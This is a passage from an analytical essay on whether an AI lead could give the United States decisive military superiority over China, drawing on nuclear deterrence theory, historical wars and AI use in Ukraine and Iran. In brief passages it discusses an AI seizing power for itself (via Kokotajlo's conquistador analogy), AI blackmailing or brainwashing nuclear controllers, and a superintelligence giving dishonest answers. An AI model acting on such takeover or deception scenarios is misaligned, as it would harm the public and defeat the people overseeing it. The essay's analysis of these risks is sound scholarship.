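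Fearon expects AI to favour the defender if both sides have similar systems. An attacker has to move into the open, where better sensors can find it, and a Chinese invasion force would have to cross the Taiwan Strait, which is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest point. Widespread hacking might also make both governments more cautious, because neither could be sure its own systems would work. An American lead would therefore be most useful for sinking an invasion fleet, which would not require finding any Chinese nuclear weapons.

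But China could threaten to use those weapons if it were losing. Fearon compares such a war to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about Taiwan can win even if its army is weaker. Suppose Taiwan is worth 10 points to China and 5 to the United States, and either country would lose 100 points in a nuclear war. China would accept up to a 10 per cent risk of nuclear war, and the United States up to 5 per cent.

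Suppose AI helped American counterforce weapons and missile defences reduce the expected American loss to 40 points. The United States would then accept a risk of up to 12.5 per cent and could run a higher risk than China would accept. An imperfect first-strike capability could therefore give the United States leverage even if it were never used.

Strategists disagree about whether leaders would reason this way. Supporters of damage limitation, long an official American policy, think losing two cities is very different from losing 20. Their critics think losing even a few cities is so terrible that limiting the damage to that level hardly matters. If the expected American loss fell only from 100 points to 90, the United States would accept a risk of less than 6 per cent, and China would still win the auction. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, a paper from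 Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, describes a similar view among optimists, who think even a vulnerable arsenal deters because a small chance of retaliation is enough.

Success in a conventional war could also make a nuclear one more likely. China's DF-26 missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so American forces that used AI to hunt for DF-26s threatening their ships might destroy nuclear ones by mistake. Chinese leaders could not easily tell such an attack from the start of a disarming strike. An American commander might therefore have to leave some targets alone, even if AI had found them all.

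### Whether people can judge a superintelligence

People have already thought of the methods discussed so far, but a superintelligence might invent others. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* compares people speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them.

Fearon answers that some limits would apply to any intelligence. It could not break the laws of physics, and it could not predict which way a general would attack if he decided by tossing a coin in private. It would also lack much of the information needed to forecast a complicated event like a war. Edward Geist of RAND makes a stronger argument, that combining enough sensor data to find every weapon may be impossible for any computer, but Winter-Levy is not sure he agrees.

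These limits rule out particular methods, but advanced AI might find others that people have not thought of. Fearon himself says he isn't sure what anyone could do if AI learned to brainwash or blackmail the people who control nuclear weapons.

He replies that people cannot usefully discuss policy if they may imagine any power that physics allows. This is a good argument against treating superintelligence as magic, but it does not justify ignoring the possibility of an unforeseen way around deterrence. A government could put the chance at 5 or 10 per cent and take precautions in proportion.

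Some precautions would be sensible however likely AI is to defeat nuclear deterrence. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official who appeared with Winter-Levy on 80,000 Hours, recommends checking nuclear systems for flaws that AI could exploit and bringing AI experts into nuclear policy. A country can also keep several very different kinds of nuclear force, so that one unexpected invention is less likely to defeat them all.

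This uncertainty is a much weaker reason for a plan that relies on disarming China. Superintelligence might find better ways to hide weapons as well as to find them, and nobody knows which would improve faster. If people cannot judge what such a system could do, a president also could not check its prediction that every Chinese missile would fail. He would have to risk American cities on that prediction when the system's developers might not yet know whether its answers were honest.

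## What wars show about technological superiority

Nobody has used superintelligence in a war, so both sides of the debate argue from older wars, which include examples that support each view. Aschenbrenner cites the 1991 Gulf War, which the side with better technology won quickly and with few losses. Mateusz cites Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the stronger side did not get the political result it wanted.

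Wars are also a biased sample of what superior technology can do, because a government that expects a crushing defeat may give way without fighting. In 1853, for example, the American commodore Matthew Perry sailed steam warships into Edo Bay. Japan's rulers knew their coastal guns could not stop him, and the next year they signed a treaty opening two ports. The weaker countries that do fight often have reason to think they can hold out, such as difficult terrain or a powerful ally.

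The best partial remedy is to look at cases that each side of the debate would choose, and to ask what the stronger combatant wanted as well as whether it won its battles.

| Case | Gap in technology | What the stronger side wanted | What it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico and Peru, from 1519 | Steel, horses and gunpowder against stone and bronze weapons | Conquest | Spanish rule for about three centuries |
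| Omdurman, 1898 | Modern rifles, machine guns and artillery against mostly spears, swords and older rifles | Control of Sudan | Control until 1956 |
| American nuclear monopoly, 1945–49 | Atomic bombs against none | To limit Soviet power without another war | No war, but Soviet control of Eastern Europe |
| Gulf War, 1991 | 20 to 30 years, by Aschenbrenner's estimate | To expel Iraq from Kuwait | Success in six weeks, with Saddam Hussein still in power |
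| Afghanistan, 2001–21 | Aircraft, satellites and night vision against rifles and homemade bombs | To remove the Taliban and build a lasting government | The Taliban fell in about two months and returned after 20 years |

### Omdurman

On 2 September 1898, Horatio Kitchener's army of about 26,000 British, Egyptian and Sudanese soldiers fought about 50,000 men of the Mahdist state, which ruled Sudan. The Mahdists charged across open ground in daylight. Around 11,000 of them died, compared with 48 of Kitchener's men. The Mahdist ruler escaped, but British-led forces killed him the following year.

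The British victory at Omdurman in 1898 was about as decisive as a battle can be, but the Mahdists had already beaten an army with better weapons than theirs. In 1883 they surrounded and destroyed an Egyptian force of about 10,000 under William Hicks, a retired British officer. Hicks had modern rifles and artillery, but his men were badly trained and short of water. By 1898 Britain had brought better guns, retrained the Egyptian army, and built a railway across the desert to supply it. The Mahdist ruler also helped Kitchener, the British commander, by attacking in daylight instead of attacking at night or making the British fight street by street.

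A weaker country could sometimes close the gap by buying weapons. Two years before Omdurman, Ethiopia used imported rifles and artillery to defeat an Italian army at Adwa, and it kept its independence for another four decades.

### The Spanish and Portuguese conquests

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and within about two years he had taken the capital of an empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro invaded the even larger Inca empire with 168 soldiers. Daniel Kokotajlo argues from these cases in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* that a small force can occasionally conquer a huge region with only moderately better technology and strategy. His main concern is an AI that seizes power for itself, but the argument would also apply to a country with a modest lead.

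Kokotajlo thinks weapons only partly explain the conquests. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have taken over Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment and trained them to use it. He thinks the Spaniards were also better at strategy and diplomacy, probably because they had more experience of conquest. Cortés and Pizarro each took an emperor hostage and ruled through him for a time.

Local allies did most of the fighting when Cortés conquered the Aztecs. By the final assault on the Aztec capital, he had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, many from cities that resented Aztec rule. Spain later broke its treaties with these allies and took control of the whole region.

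Matthew Barnett, who commented on the post, attributes the Spanish conquests mostly to disease. Before Pizarro arrived, smallpox killed the Inca emperor and his heir, and their deaths set off a civil war. Barnett points out that Europeans could not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African states had technology no better than the Aztecs' or Incas'. Africans already had immunity to Old World diseases.

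Kokotajlo replies that Cortés had captured the emperor and won important allies before smallpox reached the Aztecs, and that even after an epidemic the Spaniards were vastly outnumbered. His third case, Afonso de Albuquerque, did not benefit from a plague. Afonso usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, but he seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean from enemies who sometimes had more cannons than he did. Barnett answers that taking ports is much easier than conquering a civilisation. Kokotajlo at first cautioned that such conquests might require "times of chaos & disruption", but he withdrew this caveat after reading three long histories. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said his overall opinion had not changed.

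For the United States and China, the role of allies matters more than the dispute over disease. An American force would not find tens of thousands of armed Chinese willing to join it, unless AI became extremely good at turning people against their government. Surprise also helped the Spaniards, whose horses and guns were new to their opponents, whereas China has studied American forces for decades.

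### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949. During those years the Soviet Union imposed communist governments across Eastern Europe, including in Czechoslovakia in February 1948. In June it cut the roads and railways to West Berlin. The American monopoly on the most powerful weapon yet built did not prevent these moves, and people who doubt that a lead in AI would be decisive can cite it as a precedent.

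One answer is that the arsenal was too small. According to *The Origins of Overkill* (1983), by the historian David Alan Rosenberg, the United States had nine atomic bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. None was assembled, and a team of 39 needed more than two days to put one together. Only about 30 bombers could carry them.

Even a larger attack might not have won a war. In May 1949 a committee under the American general Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to drop atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee estimated that as many as 2.7 million people would die and that Soviet industrial capacity would fall by 30 to 40 per cent. But it did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender, and it thought the Soviet army could still advance into Western Europe.

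The other answer is that Americans chose not to use their atomic bombs in the late 1940s, a restraint that Ferguson (2026) calls striking in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*. When the Berlin blockade began, President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain, but none could carry an atomic bomb. He supplied the city by air instead, and Stalin lifted the blockade after eleven months.

Both answers are partly right, but their relative importance changed over time. In 1946 an American threat to destroy the Soviet Union would have been close to a bluff. By 1949 the United States could have killed millions of people, so restraint mattered more. It is impossible to tell how much of that restraint was moral, because the United States also had a practical reason to avoid a war in which it expected to lose Western Europe.

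The American nuclear monopoly probably had some effect on Soviet behavior. Soviet forces did not shoot down the aircraft supplying Berlin, perhaps because Stalin feared a war with a nuclear power. But David Holloway argues in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the bomb also made Stalin less willing to compromise, because he did not want to look intimidated. An American lead in AI could likewise make China cautious about starting a war but win few concessions in negotiations.

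Ferguson compares the current American lead in AI to this period. He fears that China might act before the lead grows, for example by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports, which would give it control over the island's chip factories. But the Soviet Union responded to the original monopoly by accelerating its own bomb project and using stolen American designs, rather than by attacking. China might prefer to do the same, particularly if it expects to catch up soon. Ferguson reports Anthropic's own estimate that others would match Mythos within six to 18 months.

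### Afghanistan

The war in Afghanistan shows more clearly than the nuclear monopoly that a country can have enormous military superiority and still fail. American aircraft and special forces, working with Afghan militias, drove the Taliban from power in about two months in 2001. The United States then tried to build a government that could survive without American troops. It had about 100,000 troops there at the peak, and more than 2,400 American service members died in the war. The Taliban retook Kabul in August 2021, before the last Americans had left.

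Better weapons helped the Americans win almost every large battle, but they could not make the Afghan government honest or popular. Taliban leaders could also shelter in Pakistan. In 2020 Washington agreed to withdraw, which gave the Taliban a reason to wait and Afghan soldiers reason to doubt they could win.

A supporter of the dominance doctrine could reply that the United States was not fighting for its survival. It limited its use of force and left when most Americans no longer thought the war was worth fighting. A government trying to secure lasting control over its main rival might accept much heavier losses. That is true, but the rival, defending its own country, would probably accept heavy losses too.

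### Why so few coalition soldiers died in 1991

The Dupuy Institute observes that believers in technology and believers in training both cite the Gulf War as evidence. *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle 1996) examines why the coalition's losses were so low. By Biddle's count, 240 of its 795,000 troops died, fewer than one in 3,000. Israel's loss rate in its 1967 victory was more than ten times as high. Every forecast of coalition casualties published before the Gulf War was too high, the best by a factor of three and most by a factor of more than ten.

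Biddle rejects three common explanations, including the claim that air power left Iraq without an army. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing. The units known to have fought back had at least 600 of them, more than the entire German army had in Normandy in July 1944.

Better American tanks alone do not explain the result either. The US Marines mostly used 1960s tanks without heat-detecting sights, yet lost fewer tanks than the army. At an American training centre in the Mojave Desert, army units with the latest M1A1 tanks almost always lost simulated battles to a highly skilled opposing force equipped like the Iraqis.

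Poor Iraqi soldiering doesn't explain the low losses by itself either. British troops had a similar advantage in skill over the Italians in North Africa in 1941, and Israel had one over its Arab opponents in 1967, but neither had losses nearly as low.

Biddle concludes that skill and technology multiplied each other's effects. His main example is the battle of 73 Easting, where an American cavalry regiment fought a brigade of Iraq's Republican Guard in a sandstorm on 26 February 1991. One American troop of 9 tanks and 12 lighter vehicles destroyed 69 Iraqi armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. In the whole battle, the Iraqis lost 113 armoured vehicles and destroyed one.

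The Iraqis had parked their tanks behind loose piles of sand, which marked their positions on the flat desert but could not stop a tank shell. Their forward observers gave no warning. After weeks of bombing, Iraqi crews had learned to run from their vehicles when they heard explosions, so many tanks were empty when the Americans arrived.

### Refighting the battle on a computer

Researchers reconstructed what each vehicle did in the battle, minute by minute. Biddle used an army simulation called Janus to test what would have happened if the Iraqis had corrected two of their errors, or if the Americans had lacked heat-detecting sights, lacked control of the air, or arrived in a straggling formation.

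| Iraqi errors | American technology | American formation | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor positions and no warning | Sights and air control | Tight | 2 |
| None | Sights and air control | Tight | Almost 50 |
| No warning | Sights and air control | Tight | 5 |
| Poor positions | Sights and air control | Tight | About 2 |
| Poor positions | Air control only | Tight | 39 |
| Poor positions and no warning | Air control only | Tight | 16 |
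| Poor positions and no warning | Neither | Tight | 40 |
| Poor positions and no warning | Sights and air control | Straggling | More than 25 |

When the Americans had all their technology, they lost at most three more vehicles if one of the two Iraqi errors was corrected, but nearly 50 if both were. Without the sights, warning the Iraqis was enough to raise American losses from 16 vehicles to 39. Better American technology therefore left the Iraqi defenders less room for error.

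The sights became much less useful when the Iraqis prepared their positions properly. When a tank is hidden below ground level with only its commander looking out, the enemy has nothing to shoot at. Once the commander sees the enemy, the tank moves up to fire, so the fight starts at short range, where both sides can see each other. This supports Biddle's conclusion that new weapons make little difference when both armies are skilled.

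Biddle's results are less reassuring for the weaker side than this conclusion suggests. His simulation gave the Iraqis American standards of gunnery and teamwork except where he introduced a mistake, so in the run without errors they were as skilled as the Americans but had worse equipment. If an army has to be that skilled to survive, few countries could field one. AI that helped an attacker find and exploit every mistake might be a very large advantage over China, even if a perfect defence could still defeat it.

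The simulation may also exaggerate how badly the attack would have failed. The simulated American units followed their historical movements even while losing most of their vehicles. An officer from the battle said that his plan would have been the same, but after losing 20 vehicles a real commander would probably have stopped and called for artillery. The army's own simulations found that better Iraqi positions had a smaller effect, because those simulations assumed that the positions gave less protection.

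### The argument over Biddle's explanation

Three replies appeared in the journal *International Security* in 1997. Biddle (1997), in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, sets out their arguments and answers them.

Daryl Press argued that either superior skill or superior technology would have been enough to produce the one-sided American victory in the 1991 Gulf War. At Burqan, US Marines with older equipment beat an Iraqi attack without loss. He said that at Wadi al-Batin, Iraqi shells could not penetrate American tanks even at close range. Biddle replied that defending at Burqan was much easier than attacking prepared positions. At Wadi al-Batin, at least 76 Iraqi tanks scored between four and 11 hits in total, but the Iraqis still destroyed four American tanks.

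Thomas Keaney gave air power more of the credit than Biddle did. Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts objected that Biddle relied on a single short battle, and they instead attributed the result to the coalition's better knowledge of where the forces on both sides were. Biddle replied that the simulations of that battle fill about eight of his article's 40 pages and that the rest uses evidence from across the war.

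The 2003 invasion of Iraq partly tests the idea that the side with better information wins. MIT Technology Review reports that senior headquarters had a good picture of the battlefield, but commanders at the front described their own awareness as "terrible". Their units still reached Baghdad within about three weeks. This shows that front-line units could beat a weak army without good information, but not how they would have done against a strong one.

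Press and Biddle address partly different questions, since Biddle wants to explain why so few attackers died and Press wants to explain why the war was one-sided. Press's question matters more for judging whether an advantage is decisive, because the coalition would still have driven Iraq out of Kuwait if it had lost 3,000 soldiers. But the casualties that leaders expect can affect whether they go to war. If American leaders expected AI to keep their losses in a war over Taiwan as low as in the Gulf War, they might take more risks. Biddle's work suggests they would be wrong if the Chinese forces were well trained.

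The Gulf War was also unusually favourable to the attacker, because the coalition had months to prepare and Iraq hardly interfered. Rochlin and Demchak describe critics who thought the fighting looked more like a training exercise after the first few days of air combat. China has had decades to study the war. According to The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018), Chinese military documents mainly concluded that the services must fight together with modern technology, and paid too little attention to the training that Biddle considers essential.

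In *Military Power*, Biddle tests his wider theory of force employment against two more battles, statistics and further simulations. The Ashbrook Center's *Transformation* notes that he chose battles that should have favoured explanations based on numbers or technology. In March 1918, German troops with equipment roughly equal to their opponents' broke through British lines and advanced about 40 miles. In Operation Goodwood in July 1944, British and Canadian forces attacked with many more tanks and control of the air, but a German force with about 230 tanks stopped them and destroyed around 500 of their tanks.

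Choosing hard cases makes the test fairer, but both battles were between industrial armies with similar technology, so they are better evidence about a lead of a few years than about one of several decades. Germany also suffered an estimated 250,000 casualties in the March 1918 attack, which did not win the war.

### AI in Ukraine and Iran

About six years ago, the engineer Missy Cummings said in Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues' *Policy Roundtable* that very few military systems in use relied on AI. By May 2025, more than 20,000 people in the American armed forces were using Maven, a system that combines data and helps find targets, according to a Financial Times report that Ferguson quotes.

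In Ukraine, AI often guides a small drone through the last part of its flight, when jamming may have cut the link to its operator. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that this guidance raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of these ranges, a unit would need about 1.3 drones per hit instead of nearly seven. The hit rates are estimates from the field, not results of a controlled comparison.

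The increase in hits did not produce a breakthrough for either army in 2025, partly because both had drones and both adapted. Ferguson finds the evidence that AI makes drones more lethal compelling, and he notes that death rates at the front are exceptionally high. So AI has probably helped both armies kill more soldiers without giving either victory.

Opponents can adapt to an advanced weapon in weeks. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute told Congress in 2024 that the American Excalibur artillery shell, which steers by satellite, at first hit its target about 70 per cent of the time in Ukraine. Six weeks later, after the Russians had adjusted their jamming, it hit 6 per cent of the time. Excalibur doesn't use AI, and AI guidance is a partial answer to this kind of jamming. But Russia also got around jamming without AI, by controlling drones through long fibre-optic cables, and Ukraine copied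 the method within about a year.

These drones also do not depend on a lead in frontier models. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) reports that Ukraine uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, running on cheap boards with roughly a fourteenth of the power of an Nvidia H200. It also describes a Chinese dataset for training a model to recognise radars and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers. China could train such a model without matching the best American systems.

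The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in 2026 is a better test of a large gap in AI, because Iran has nothing comparable to American frontier models. The Pentagon said it struck more than 2,000 targets in four days. Maven and Anthropic's Claude helped analyse the data. Ferguson thinks that press reports "almost certainly exaggerate" the importance of AI, and nobody has published a comparison with a similar campaign fought without AI.

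By striking faster, the United States used up a large share of some of its missile stocks, which will take many months to replace. The faster strikes also did not force Iran to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage through which much of the Gulf's oil is shipped. When Ferguson wrote in June, Iran had kept the strait closed mostly with threats, a few drone strikes and mines. The bombing of a girls' primary school in the town of Minab showed that terrible mistakes can happen in a fast campaign, though the reports do not establish what part AI played.

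### A gap larger than any of these

Aschenbrenner's prediction of a century of military progress in a decade goes well beyond these wars. At that pace, a five-year lead would equal 50 years of ordinary progress, the gap between Kitchener's army at Omdurman in 1898 and the American forces during the Berlin blockade in 1948, which had jet fighters and atomic bombs.

Good training might not save an army in a conventional battle if its technology were fifty years behind its opponent's. In Biddle's analysis, dug-in tanks survive because heat-detecting sights cannot see through earth, but another fifty years of invention might produce a way around that limit. His finding that skilled armies can resist better technology would then no longer apply. No two skilled armies with a technology gap that large have fought a modern war, so we cannot check whether the finding would hold.

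A wider technological gap would not necessarily bring better political results. The Taliban were even further behind the United States than Iraq had been in 1991, yet the United States achieved less of what it wanted in Afghanistan because its goals were much more ambitious. AI could change this if it made foreign rule easier. American soldiers in Afghanistan often could not speak to the people they met or tell insurgents from farmers. A system that translated every conversation and tracked every phone might have helped them, but it would not have made Afghans want to be governed by leaders the United States chose.

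If China trailed by several months, its position would be closer to that of the Soviet Union in the 1940s or Russia in Ukraine. Both were industrial powers that could copy a weapon or find a way around it. China has more factories and engineers than either of them had, so it would probably adapt at least as fast. If the lead grew to the equivalent of decades, China would probably lose conventional battles badly. But unlike the losing side in any of these wars, China could respond by destroying its enemy's cities with nuclear weapons.
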